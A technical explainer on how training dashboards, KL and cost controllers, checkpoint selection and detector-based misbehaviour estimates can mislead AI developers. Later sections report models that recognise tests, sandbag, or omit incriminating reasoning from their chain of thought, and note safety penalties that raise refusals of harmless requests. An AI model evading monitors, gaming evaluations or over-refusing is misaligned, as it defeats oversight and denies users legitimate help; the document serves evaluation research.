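The constant c is hard to calculate because it depends on every possible output. KLPO replaces c with the sampler's average reward plus β times the KL divergence from the sampler to the current policy. Zhang also derives a version that works on individual tokens and, unlike GRPO, needs only one answer per prompt.

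In the harmful-action example, if the reward is −100 for the harmful action and 0 for anything else, and β is 50, the best policy takes the harmful action 0.14% of the time. KLPO leaves out the importance ratio of 20, so each harmful sample pushes the policy a twentieth as hard as it would with the full importance weight. But the target is correct, and the push continues until the policy reaches it.

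This guarantee requires a model flexible enough to represent the best policy exactly. Otherwise, KLPO and the importance-weighted method can converge to different policies. KLPO gives most weight to errors on outputs that the sampler produced often, so it may leave a large error on an output that the sampler rarely produced, even if the current policy produces it frequently.

The sampler must also be able to produce any text that the trainer can, which top-k sampling prevents. Developers must not filter the texts by their results. DAPO breaks this condition when it discards groups with identical rewards. Because KLPO measures distance from a recent sampler, its KL penalty limits how far each round of training moves the model, but not the total distance from an earlier model that passed its safety tests.

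## Training logs and the decisions made from them

Developers follow a training run on a dashboard, a page of charts that the training software updates every few steps. They use it to decide when to stop training and which version of the model to keep. The software often averages, filters or rescales a number before displaying it, so developers can miss a real problem with the model or see one that isn't there.

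### When the loss is not a number

Arithmetic errors can make a training loss infinite or NaN ("not a number", the result of an operation such as dividing zero by zero). By default, Hugging Face's *Trainer*, the standard training program in the Transformers library, keeps these values out of the log by replacing each one with the average loss of the current logging window. The window is 500 steps long unless the user changes it. If the loss averages 2.0 for 300 steps and is NaN for the next 200, the log shows about 2.0.

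The filter changes only the logged loss. The program still computes the gradient and applies it to the model, and the gradient of a NaN loss usually contains NaN as well. The Trainer also shrinks any gradient whose overall length exceeds 1. If one entry is NaN, the length is also NaN, so the rescaling spreads NaN to every parameter and the model then outputs only NaN.

von Platen (2021), in *Add nan/inf logging filter*, tested the filter by training a tiny GPT-2 model at a learning rate of one billion, with and without it, and checking each log for NaN and infinite losses. A learning rate that high would destroy any model, so the test shows what the filter can hide.

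Something similar seems to have happened by accident to roadtoagi, in *nan or 0.0 loss when training with flash attention*, a discussion on Hugging Face's website. This user trained the same text classifier twice, changing only the code that computes attention, a central operation in these models. The faster code broke the model:

| | Working run | Broken run |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss, first pass through the data | 0.368 | 0.462 |
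| Training loss, second pass | 0.170 | 0.0 |
| Average training loss | 0.269 | 0.231 |
| Gradient norm, second pass | 1.19 | NaN |
| Loss on test data, second pass | 0.217 | NaN |

The broken run had the lower average training loss of the two, and the script finished by printing "Model saved successfully." The filter would explain the loss of 0.0, although nobody in the discussion mentions it. If every step in a window fails, there is no valid loss to average, and the running total stays at zero. Another user in the discussion saw a loss of 0.0 and a NaN gradient norm an hour and a half into a run that had six hours left.

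Filtering out NaN losses can be useful because a single NaN makes the average of a whole window NaN. In *Wav2vec2 xlsr nan train loss*, a user training a speech recognition model lost the training curve after about 60 steps, yet the test loss and error rates kept falling all weekend. Programs that train in the FP16 number format commonly skip any update whose gradient is infinite or NaN, so a failed step does not necessarily harm the model. Training in BF16, which roadtoagi used, usually runs without that protection. A log could keep the curve readable and still show failures by reporting the average of the valid losses next to a count of the failed steps.

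Oumi (2025), an open-source training platform, treats a NaN loss as an almost certain sign that training is going badly. It has a callback, code that runs whenever the trainer writes to its log, which raises an error if a chosen metric is NaN or infinite. Oumi installs the callback only when the user turns on performance metrics, and it checks only the loss. If the Trainer's filter is on, the callback receives the replaced value and raises no error. It would not have stopped roadtoagi's run, where the logged loss was 0.0, unless it had also checked the gradient norm.

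Checks are more reliable when they run before logging. PyTorch's *Source code for ignite.handlers.terminate_on_nan* defines a handler that examines the raw output of each training step. Hugging Face's *Debugging* describes a detector in Transformers, which users must switch on, for NaN and infinite values in a model's weights and activations (its internal signals).

### When a loss of zero is normal

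In *Huggingface trl GRPO loss is always zero*, a forum user worried about a log that also showed a loss of 0.0. This time the gradient norm was 0.098, and the model was learning.

At the first update on a new batch, every importance ratio is 1, so apart from any KL penalty the GRPO loss is minus the average advantage. The advantages in each group sum to zero. With two equally long answers whose advantages are 1 and −1, the loss is −(1 − 1)/2 = 0. But the ratios have nonzero derivatives, so the gradient is −(∇log π(y₁) − ∇log π(y₂))/2, and a gradient descent step makes the first answer more likely and the second less likely.

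The remaining loss is the KL penalty. Someone replying in the same thread multiplied the final KL, 0.00055, by the penalty's weight of 0.04 and got 0.000022, almost exactly the average loss the program reported at the end. The intermediate entries probably show 0.0 because the Trainer rounds them to four decimal places.

The loss of a newer run may differ from zero for an equally uninformative reason. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* describes a version of TRL that averages the loss over all tokens instead of within each answer first, so long answers count for more. If a right answer with an advantage of 1 has 100 tokens and a wrong one with an advantage of −1 has 300, the loss is −(100 − 300)/400, or 0.5. If the lengths were swapped, it would be −0.5. With no KL penalty, which is TRL's default, a trend in this loss mostly shows whether the worse answers are getting longer or shorter relative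 to the better ones.

von Csefalvay (2026), in *The post-training instrument cluster*, a guide for practitioners, advises GRPO users to ignore the trend of the loss and look only for sudden jumps. That seems right, provided that they also watch the gradient norm, which distinguishes the two zeros.

### Other curves that hardly move

The loss is not the only GRPO or PPO curve whose value is largely fixed in advance. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* recommends checking that the average importance ratio stays near 1, and warns that a value such as 2 or 0.1 means the policy is changing too fast. The warning is sound, but a value near 1 is weak reassurance. Over the old policy's own outputs, the new probability divided by the old one averages exactly 1 however different the policies are, for the same reason that r averages 1 in k3. If the old policy chose two tokens equally often and the new one chooses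 them 90% and 10% of the time, the ratios are 1.8 and 0.2, and their average is 1. (The software measures the ratio on the texts it is training on, so the average can drift somewhat.)

The estimated KL divergence between the two policies would reveal the change. TRL reserves k2 for logging, so users can't choose it for the PPO penalty. The logged value measures how far each update has moved the policy. It is biased, but consecutive policies are usually so close that the bias is negligible. In the two-token example, k2 gives 0.73 and the true KL from old to new is 0.51, but either number should alarm a developer.

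The clip fraction, the share of tokens whose ratio PPO has clipped, would show the change too. But TRL's PPO makes four passes over each batch by default and charts the average. If it clips 0%, 2%, 6% and 12% of tokens on successive passes, the chart shows 5%, less than half of the last value. TRL's GRPO makes one update per batch by default, so its clip fraction is zero at any learning rate, and the zero is not evidence that updates are small.

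Metric names can also be confusing. TRL defines clip_ratio/region_mean as the share of tokens clipped, but von Csefalvay describes it as the share inside the permitted range, so a reading of 0.02 could mean that 2% or 98% of tokens were clipped. RLinf's *Training Metrics* uses "clipped_ratio" for the average importance ratio after clipping, which should be near 1. In TRL, completions/clipped_ratio is the share of answers that reached the length limit, so a value near 1 would mean that almost none finished.

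The most consequential case may be reward_std, which von Csefalvay calls the most important metric for GRPO because it measures how much the rewards differ within each group. This was true of TRL in 2025, when Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* defined it as the average spread within groups, and Swift, another training library, still computes it that way. TRL's current version computes the spread over the whole batch. Suppose the policy answers half of its prompts correctly every time and the other half wrongly every time:

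| Metric | Value |
|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.5 |
| reward_std within groups | 0 |
| reward_std over the whole batch | 0.5 |
| Share of groups with identical rewards | 100% |

GRPO learns nothing from this batch. Von Csefalvay's guide includes code that prints a warning when reward_std falls below 0.05. The code would print that warning for this batch under the older definition of reward_std, but not under the newer one, which gives 0.5, the largest value possible for rewards of 0 and 1.

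TRL also logs the metric in the last row of the table under the name `frac_reward_zero_std`. verl-omni's *Training Metrics* treats a persistent value above 0.5 as a sign that the tasks have become too easy or were too hard to begin with. A policy that gets every answer right has nothing more to learn from those prompts. The two causes call for different responses, so developers should read this metric together with the average reward.

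Some programs chart the advantages themselves. In an outline of a book chapter on GRPO, Manning notes that their mean should always be close to zero and suggests using their standard deviation to see whether there is still something to learn. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, so the advantages have a standard deviation of 1 in every group with differing rewards (a mixed group) and 0 in every other group. The standard deviation over the batch is therefore the square root of the share of mixed groups, or 0.6 if 36% are mixed, and does not depend on how large the reward differences were.

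A few more curves invite simpler mistakes:

| Curve | What the software computes | Mistaken reading |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm (Trainer) | The gradient's length before the limit of 1 applies | A norm of 5.6 means an update 5.6 times the limit |
| kl (TRL's GRPO) | KL to the reference, logged only if there is a penalty | No curve means no movement |
| policy/approxkl_avg (PPO) | Distance from the previous policy | A low value means the policy is near the reference model |
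| objective/entropy (PPO) | −log probability, summed over each answer | A rise means more varied text, when answers may only be longer |

Answer length has the same problem as a capped reward. Suppose half the answers end naturally at 500 tokens and the rest would run to 3,000, but the program stops them at 1,000. TRL would report an average length of 750 tokens, or 500 for the answers that finished. Without the limit, the average would be 1,750. A developer who used either reported figure to choose a new limit would set it too low again.

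A KL curve also does not always show which penalty produced it. verl's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* describes a "k1+" option that, like k3+, takes its gradient from k2. "k1" and "k1+" give identical numbers for the same policy and texts, but only "k1+" pulls the policy toward the reference model on average. A developer would have to read the configuration file to know which one was used.

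### Rescaled rewards and smoothed curves

The PPO trainer in Hugging Face's TRL library logs a metric called objective/rlhf_reward, which is the reward model's score minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. Hugging Face recommends checking that this metric keeps rising. It is a fair measure of what training maximizes when β is fixed, as it is in TRL's current version. If the software adjusts β during the run, the metric can rise even though the policy hasn't changed. For example, with a score of 3 and a KL divergence of 10, lowering β from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the metric from 1 to 2.

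Developers need the raw reward to tell how a policy is changing, because a chart drawn after normalization can hide or distort the trend. If the training program subtracts each batch's mean reward before plotting, the curve stays at zero while the policy improves or collapses. If it divides by a running standard deviation instead, a noisier grader looks like a worse policy.

Most dashboards can also smooth a curve. Exponential smoothing replaces each point with a weighted average of the new value and the previous smoothed value:

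smoothed value = a × previous smoothed value + (1 − a) × new value.

Suppose a loss is steady at 2 and jumps to 102 for a single step. With a = 0.9, the smoothed curve rises by a tenth of the jump, to 12, and then decays back towards 2. With a = 0.99, it reaches 3. The next table shows what a developer gains and loses at each setting, assuming the noise in each point is independent.

| a | Height of a one-step spike of 100 | Remaining noise | Points until half of a lasting change is visible |
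|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no smoothing) | 100 | 100% | 1 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 50% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 23% | 7 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 7% | 69 |

Smoothing a chart doesn't bias the long-run average, because the height removed from a spike is spread over the points that follow. It also makes small, lasting changes easier to see, which is often what a developer wants. But one bad update can permanently damage a model, and such an update is harder to spot on a smoothed chart.

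The Trainer averages the loss over the logging window before the dashboard smooths it. With 500 steps per window, the jump of 100 adds only 0.2 to the logged point, and smoothing with a = 0.9 reduces that to 0.02. A chart of each window's maximum would preserve the spike. TRL does something similar for clipping by logging the largest clip fraction at the upper limit as well as the average.

### Holding the KL at a target

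Some programs act on these numbers without waiting for a person. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained language models with a KL penalty whose weight β adjusts itself. The developer chooses a target for the KL, and after each batch the software computes

error = clip((estimated KL − target) / target, −0.2, 0.2)

new β = β × (1 + 0.1 × error).

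β rises when the KL is too high, so the penalty pulls the policy back, and falls when the KL is too low, so the policy can move further. The clipping limits changes in β to 2% per batch, so β needs at least 35 batches to double and a single outlier estimate can't upset training.

The controller holds the *estimated* KL at its target, so a steady bias in the estimate shifts the true KL without showing up on the KL chart. If the target is 6 and the estimate reads 25% high, the true KL settles at 4.8 (6 / 1.25). If the estimate reads 20% low, the true KL settles at 7.5 (6 / 0.8). The chart shows 6 in both cases. β is more informative because a biased estimate makes it settle at a different level than it did in comparable runs.

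The size of k2's error depends on whether the software applies it to whole texts or to single tokens. On Schulman's normal distributions, k2's relative bias was half the true KL. If whole texts behaved this way, a target of 6 would hold the true KL at only 2.6. If the software instead applied k2 to each of 1,200 tokens with a KL of 0.005 and added the results, the relative bias would be about a quarter of 1%.

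Even an unbiased estimate can lead to the wrong KL, because the controller clips large errors. Suppose the estimate is skewed, as k3's can be, so that it is five-sixths of the true KL in nine batches out of ten and two and a half times the true KL in the tenth. Its average is correct. When the true KL equals the target of 6, the relative errors are −0.167 and 1.5, but the clip reduces the second to 0.2. The average error is then 0.9 × (−0.167) + 0.1 × 0.2, or −0.13, so the controller lowers β until the policy settles at a KL of about 7.0, 17% above the target. Symmetric noise would not cause this shift. A developer could avoid most of it by averaging several batches before clipping.

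A sampling fault that makes the estimated KL negative has a worse effect. It holds the error at −0.2, so β shrinks by 2% per batch and falls to 13% of its starting value after 100 batches. The controller weakens the KL penalty because the fault produces the same error as a policy that has barely moved.

In many projects a steady bias in this estimate does no harm. A developer who settles on a target of 6 by trying several values and reading the resulting texts has already allowed for the bias, because the target was chosen with the same estimator. The bias causes problems when someone copies the 6 into a program that uses another estimator, or cites it as evidence of how close the model is to one that passed its safety tests.

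Even an accurate KL at the right target does not show what the policy has learned. In one of Ziegler and colleagues' runs, a bug reversed the sign of the reward. Because the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, the policy stayed close to ordinary language instead of producing gibberish. Human raters had been giving sexually explicit text very low scores, so the model learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished.

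### Stopping rules

A stopping rule based on a biased estimate ends training too early or too late. If a developer stops training when the estimated KL passes 10, and the estimate is 25% too high, the true KL is only 8 when training stops.

Noise also matters, because the more often a rule checks an estimate, the more likely it is to be triggered by chance. Suppose the true KL is steady at 9 and each estimate is unbiased, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A single estimate has a 2.3% chance of exceeding 10, but the chance that at least one of 100 independent estimates does is 90%. Smoothing the estimates with a = 0.9 would make a false alarm very unlikely, but if the true KL jumped to 11, the smoothed estimate would take seven checks to exceed 10.

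Stopping too early is usually the less harmful mistake, but the same effect is more dangerous when a good score ends training. Suppose a developer trains until the average harm score falls below 0.1. The true score stays at 0.2, and each measurement has a standard deviation of 0.05. Within 50 checks, there is a 68% chance that a measurement falls below 0.1 and ends the run. The recorded score is then less than half the true one, though every measurement was unbiased. A second measurement on new outputs would be unbiased, because the decision to stop didn't depend on it.

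### Safety limits enforced by an adjustable penalty

The KL controller has a close relative in safety training. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) trains one model to score how helpful an answer is and another, the cost model, to score how harmful it is. The policy then maximizes

average reward − λ × average cost,

and the software adjusts λ, the weight on harm, as it goes. It raises λ when the estimated average cost is above a limit and lowers it when the cost is below. The weight stops moving when the estimated cost equals the limit, or when it is nearly zero because the policy meets the limit without any pressure.

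As with the KL, the controller applies the limit to the estimate. If the cost model reads 0.1 too low on average, the true average cost settles 0.1 above the limit. Capping the cost of each answer does more damage. Suppose a harmful answer has a true cost of 100, a harmless one has a cost of 0, and the limit on the average is 0.5. The limit then allows 0.5% of answers to be harmful. If the software caps each cost at 10, the estimated average doesn't reach 0.5 until 5% of answers are harmful. The true average is then 5, ten times the limit, but the dashboard shows the policy exactly at the limit.

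Ordinary noise is less of a problem here than in the KL controller. Dai and colleagues' update uses the cost without clipping the error, so random errors in both directions largely cancel over many steps.

An average can also hide harm even when it is estimated exactly. Costs in Safe RLHF are negative for safe answers, so very safe answers can offset harmful ones. If 90% of answers cost −1 and 10% cost 9, the average is zero. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this safety compensation in *Enhancing Safety in RLHF via Rectified Policy Optimization*. Their method raises any prompt's negative cost to zero, so a safe response to one prompt cannot offset a harmful response to another. In the example, if each answer belongs to a different prompt, the average becomes 0.9 and the penalty keeps rising.

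The floor has the usual upward bias, so training treats a borderline prompt with a noisy cost as a violation. This error makes the policy more cautious, and a developer may prefer it to an error that permits harm. But the policy will probably also refuse more harmless requests, especially where the cost model is noisy.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) use a deliberately biased, pessimistic estimate of a policy's cost during training. They then test the finished policy on data not used in training, and accept it only if an upper confidence bound on its cost is within the limit. The evidence that the policy is safe comes from this test, which the pessimistic estimate makes the policy more likely to pass.

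### Choosing the best checkpoint

At the end of a run, developers often compare checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different points in training) and keep the one with the best score. The Trainer has a setting that does this automatically. When training ends, it reloads the checkpoint with the lowest loss on test data, unless the user names another metric.

Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good, with a true accuracy of 60%, and each measured score is unbiased with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of ten independent, normally distributed scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the true value, so the winner's score averages 63.1%. Every one of the ten estimates is unbiased, but the reported number is 3.1 points too high. The excess grows slowly with the number of candidates:

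| Checkpoints compared | Average overstatement, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

If the score measures harm and the developer picks the lowest, the report understates the harm by the same amount.

Developers usually score every checkpoint on the same questions, which reduces the overstatement of the best score. An unusually easy set of questions raises all the scores and doesn't affect which one is highest. If the checkpoints share three-quarters of the variance in this way, the overstatement for ten checkpoints falls by half, to 0.77 standard deviations.

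Choosing the checkpoint with the best score is still sensible. If the checkpoints' true accuracies also vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, the winner of ten scores about 4.4 points above the average checkpoint. Half of that lead is luck, so on average the developer gets a model that is 2.2 points better than the average checkpoint, with a score that overstates its accuracy by the same amount.

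To get an unbiased score for the winning checkpoint, the developer can test it again on questions that weren't used to choose it. Keeping the other checkpoints also helps, because their scores show how much of the winner's lead may be luck. Hugging Face's *Trainer features* describes an option that saves disk space by keeping only the best checkpoint, which makes it impossible to score the others again. The new score is unbiased only if the developer accepts it whatever it is. If a disappointing result leads them to test the runner-up on the same new questions, and then the next, they are choosing a winner again, which biases the score upward.

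## Estimating how often a model misbehaves

Developers want to know how often a model misbehaves, before they release it and while people are using it. Nobody can read millions of transcripts, so a detector, often another language model, flags the suspicious ones. The detector misses some violations and flags some harmless transcripts, so the share it flags can differ from the true rate of misbehaviour. Correcting for these errors can produce a negative estimate, which a report might show as zero.

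### Correcting the flag rate

Let t be the true rate of misbehaviour. The detector's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of violations that it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless transcripts that it flags. On average,

flag rate = t × TPR + (1 − t) × FPR.

Solving for t gives

t = (flag rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. It is unbiased if the TPR and FPR are known exactly.

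Suppose a detector has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 1%, and it flags 90 of the 10,000 transcripts it checks in a week. Harmless transcripts alone should produce about 100 flags, so the estimated rate of misbehavior is (0.9% − 1%) / 0.79, or −0.13%. Chance alone can produce a negative estimate like this. If the model never misbehaved, the detector would raise 90 flags or fewer in about one week out of six.

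If the true rate is zero, the weekly estimates have a standard deviation of 0.126 percentage points. Replacing negative estimates with zero raises the average to 0.4 times that standard deviation, or about 0.05%. The next table shows what a year of such weeks would look like.

| Figure recorded each week | Average over 52 weeks | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected estimate | 0% | 0.017% |
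| Corrected estimate, floored at zero | 0.05% | 0.010% |
| Uncorrected flag rate | 1% | 0.014% |

The floored average is five standard errors above zero, so an analyst would conclude that the model sometimes misbehaves. With a million transcripts a week, the average would imply 500 violations a week that never happened.

Floored figures also distort comparisons. If two models never misbehave but one was tested on 10,000 transcripts and the other on 1,000, their floored estimates average 0.05% and 0.16%, so the model with the smaller test appears to misbehave about three times as often. If a model's true rate falls from 0.1% to zero, its floored weekly average falls only from 0.115% to 0.05%, which understates the improvement by about a third.

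When the true rate is zero, the uncorrected flag rate has 20 times the bias of the floored estimate. It also makes changes hard to see, because doubling the true rate from 0.1% to 0.2% raises the flag rate only from 1.08% to 1.16%. For this detector, the flag rate is too high when the true rate is below 4.8% and too low when it is above.

Near that crossover, the uncorrected flag rate can be a better estimate than the corrected rate. With only 100 transcripts and a true rate of 5%, its typical error is 2.2 percentage points, compared with 2.7 for the corrected rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) notes that epidemiologists have long known that the correction can increase the mean squared error. But a developer can't tell whether the flag rate is close to the true rate without already knowing the true rate.

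### Estimating the detector's errors

Developers must estimate the TPR and FPR from human-labelled transcripts. If the 1% FPR came from 1,000 harmless transcripts, its standard error is 0.31 percentage points. The 95% interval for the true misbehaviour rate in the example then runs from −0.94% to 0.69%. If the FPR were known exactly, the interval would run from −0.36% to 0.11%. Averaging a year of weekly estimates doesn't remove the added uncertainty, because the same error in the FPR affects every week's estimate.

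*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the correction to language models that grade answers as right or wrong. Its interval accounts for both the sampling error in the test and the uncertainty about the judge's error rates, and is cut off at 0 and 1. One simulation used 1,000 test answers, 200 labelled ones, and a judge that accepted 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. At all 21 true accuracies tried, the 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. Intervals around the judge's raw score almost never contained it, except at a few accuracies.

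Another test of the method used Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. GPT-4.1-mini judged the pairs of answers, and human votes on a tenth of the pairs provided the calibration data. The correction reduced the bias for all six models, and the intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

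It may be better to use the human labels directly. Lee and colleagues examined seven judges on Chatbot Arena, and none was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to have a lower variance than the average of the human labels, even with unlimited machine-graded answers. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

The detector must be even more accurate when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose the true rate is 1% and people label a random sample of transcripts. With the detector in the example, the corrected estimate has about 1.8 times the variance of a simple count of violations in the labelled transcripts. PPI++, which Fiedler recommends considering, starts from that count and adjusts it based on the difference between the flag rates in all traffic and in the labelled sample. Its variance would be about 0.65 times that of the count alone.

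When there are few flags, a person can also read them all and discard the false alarms. The estimate is then the number of confirmed violations divided by 0.8n, where 0.8 is the TPR and n is the number of transcripts. This estimate is unbiased and never negative, but the developer still needs to know the TPR, which is hard to measure for rare behaviour.

### When the detector's errors change

Developers often put extra violations in the labelled set so that they can measure the TPR. Lee and colleagues show that these extra violations don't bias the Rogan–Gladen estimator, provided that the TPR and FPR are the same in the labelled set and the traffic, but can badly bias other methods. One simple alternative subtracts the flag rate from the true violation rate in the labelled set and adds the difference to the flag rate in the traffic. If half of the labelled transcripts are violations, the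 detector flags 40.5% of the set, so the difference is 9.5 percentage points. If 1% of the traffic is violations, the detector flags 1.79% of it, and this method gives an estimate of 11.3%, while the Rogan–Gladen estimate is 1%.

The Rogan–Gladen estimator fails when the detector's error rates change. Suppose users begin asking about topics that the detector handles better, and the FPR falls from 1% to 0.5%. If the developer keeps using 1%, the estimate is negative on average for any true rate up to 0.63%, and a chart that replaces negative estimates with zero shows zero in most weeks. If the FPR rises to 2% instead, the estimate is about 1.3% even when the model never misbehaves. The overestimate prompts an investigation, but the zero floor hides the underestimate, so misbehaviour can go unnoticed.

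If the detector's false positive rate fell far enough, an estimate that is allowed to go below zero would reveal it. For example, 60 flags in 10,000 transcripts give an estimate of −0.51%, about four standard deviations below zero. A result that low is very unlikely to be due to chance, so a developer who saw it would have good reason to recalibrate the detector.

The TPR can also differ between models. In the next table, a developer calibrates the detector on model A and uses the same rates for model B, whose violations are harder to detect.

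| Model | True rate | TPR | Flag rate | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 80% | 1.79% | 1.00% |
| B | 2% | 20% | 1.38% | 0.48% |

Model B misbehaves twice as often, but its estimated rate is about half of model A's. Fiedler found a similar reversal in real data, where language models judged two other models' answers to multiple-choice questions. The effect of a mismatch is proportional to 1/J, where J is the TPR minus the FPR. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B's. Using one calibration for both models gave a confident estimate that ranked the less accurate model higher. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model before comparing them.

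This problem could affect a comparison in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. If the monitor caught half as large a share of Astra's violations as of Sol's, the two models could have misbehaved equally often. A monitor that also sees the model's actions would be less affected, so Astra may well have misbehaved less often than Sol, but the flag counts can't show how much less.

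### When a test finds nothing

If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no violations in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Seeing none is therefore compatible with any rate up to about 3/n at 95% confidence. After 10,000 transcripts with no violations detected, the rate could still be as high as about 300 per million. If the detector catches only 80% of violations, the limit rises to 3/(0.8n), or 375 per million. A kind of misbehaviour that never appeared in 54,000 simulated tasks could still occur about once in 18,000.

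These limits apply only if the test resembles real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) argues that most evaluations cover too few situations, are unrepresentative, and are easy for models to recognize as tests. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes an alternative that tests a new model on realistic conversations before its release. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, the method correctly predicted whether errors would become more or less common 92% of the time in tests with GPT-5 models. That would help a developer decide what to investigate, but a method can predict the direction of a change correctly and still estimate the error rate inaccurately.

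More trials don't help if the model behaves well because it knows it is being tested. Transformer quotes a warning about Astra from Apollo, an outside evaluator. Astra often recognized tests, so Apollo did not consider the model's low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence about its alignment.

### Probabilities too small to sample

A developer would need about three billion outputs with no violations to show by sampling that a behaviour occurs less than once in a billion outputs. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) looked for methods that need fewer samples. They gave random inputs to small language models and estimated how often a particular token would be the model's top choice. They used about 4.3 billion samples to measure the true probabilities, which were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, but allowed each method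 to run the model only 65,536 times.

One approach was importance sampling, which draws more of the inputs likely to trigger the output and gives each success a smaller weight to compensate. It is unbiased in principle, but the estimate is zero if none of the sampled inputs triggers the output. As with k3, most estimates are too low, and rare large values keep the average correct.

Another method, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), doesn't require finding a trigger. It records the model's internal signals just before the output, splits each record into two parts, and combines every first part with every second part. This can turn 65,536 records into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The method treats the two parts as independent, and its estimate is biased if they aren't.

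Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p with the penalty p/q − log(p/q) − 1. An estimate ten times too low gets a penalty of 6.7, while one ten times too high gets 1.4. An estimate of zero gets an infinite penalty, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a fitted formula that could raise the zeros slightly. After this adjustment, importance sampling beat QLD. But they fitted the formula using the true probabilities, which a developer would not have.

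In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the test with a score that remains finite at zero, so the estimates needed no adjustment. For the rarest outputs, importance sampling often gave zero, while QLD's estimates were generally too high. They also proposed a method that estimates a rare event's probability in stages. For example, it can treat a one-in-a-million event as six successive events, each with a one-in-ten probability that is easy to estimate. The method draws its samples from a fitted approximation of the model's internal signals, so a poor fit biases the result.

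When the scoring penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, the staged method beat QLD on two of the three models and tied on the other. When it penalized underestimates much more, QLD did better because its estimates were biased upward. Parulekar and Liu suggest that a method that overestimates may therefore be preferable for audits of catastrophic risks. The tests used only single tokens and models with at most four layers, so they provide little evidence about complex misbehaviour in large models.

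In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied larger models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each prompt, they measured the probability of a harmful output, which can be above zero even if the model nearly always refuses. They then transformed the probabilities so that the highest ones should lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of prompts. They fitted a line to the ten riskiest prompts in a small test and used it to forecast the highest probability in a much larger set.

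Forecasts of the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts, based on tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts, were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The average error was still 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of 50, so some of the other forecasts must have been wrong by factors of thousands.

The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts. Jones and colleagues call both methods biased because an unbiased one should be too low half the time, so the bias is in the median rather than the average. They consider underestimates more dangerous because they give developers a false sense of security.

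Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether they contained a key term, such as an ingredient. The forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average, probably in part because the probabilities were much larger. They never forecast for sets of prompts more than about a thousand times the size of the test set, and they assumed that users would send the same kinds of prompts as those in the test.

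### Discarding negative effects

Some safety metrics measure how well a monitor detects misbehaviour rather than how often it happens. OpenAI's metric for monitoring a chain of thought, g-mean², is the TPR multiplied by the true negative rate (the share of negative cases that the monitor leaves unflagged). A monitor that flagged everything would therefore score zero, while the detector in the earlier example would score 0.80 × 0.99, or 0.79.

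In some of OpenAI's tests, researchers change a prompt, for example by hinting at a wrong answer, and test whether a monitor can tell that the change affected the model. The effect is the rate of the target behaviour with the change minus the rate without it. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the metric g-mean² is meaningless if the change has no positive effect, so OpenAI excludes every problem whose estimated effect is zero or negative.

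Excluding zero and negative estimates of an effect creates more bias than flooring them at zero. Suppose a change has no effect on a behaviour that occurs half the time, and researchers take 30 samples with the change and 30 without. Flooring would raise the average estimated effect from 0 to 0.05, while excluding would raise it to 0.11.

Nearly half of the problems with no true effect pass this filter, and the monitor then loses marks for missing an influence that didn't exist. In one training run, the score on a test of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) seemed to fall, which could have meant the model was learning to hide its reasoning. Guan and colleagues found that the effect itself had shrunk towards zero, so the metric was increasingly measuring noise.

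The new filter splits each group of 30 samples, using 18 to check that the effect is more than 1.96 standard errors above zero and the other 12 to calculate the score. Using the same samples for both would favour lucky results, as choosing the best checkpoint does. From about step 600 onward, fewer than 10% of the problems in the sandbagging test passed the filter, so OpenAI now treats those scores as too unreliable to report. The filter still excludes a problem if the effect in the 12 scoring samples is not positive, so some bias probably remains.

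*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) also uses g-mean² but includes only cases where the change alters the output at least 5% of the time. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) caps a related score at 1 for each question. If the true score is 1 and the estimates have a standard deviation of 0.2, this cap lowers their average to 0.92, and adding more questions doesn't correct this bias.

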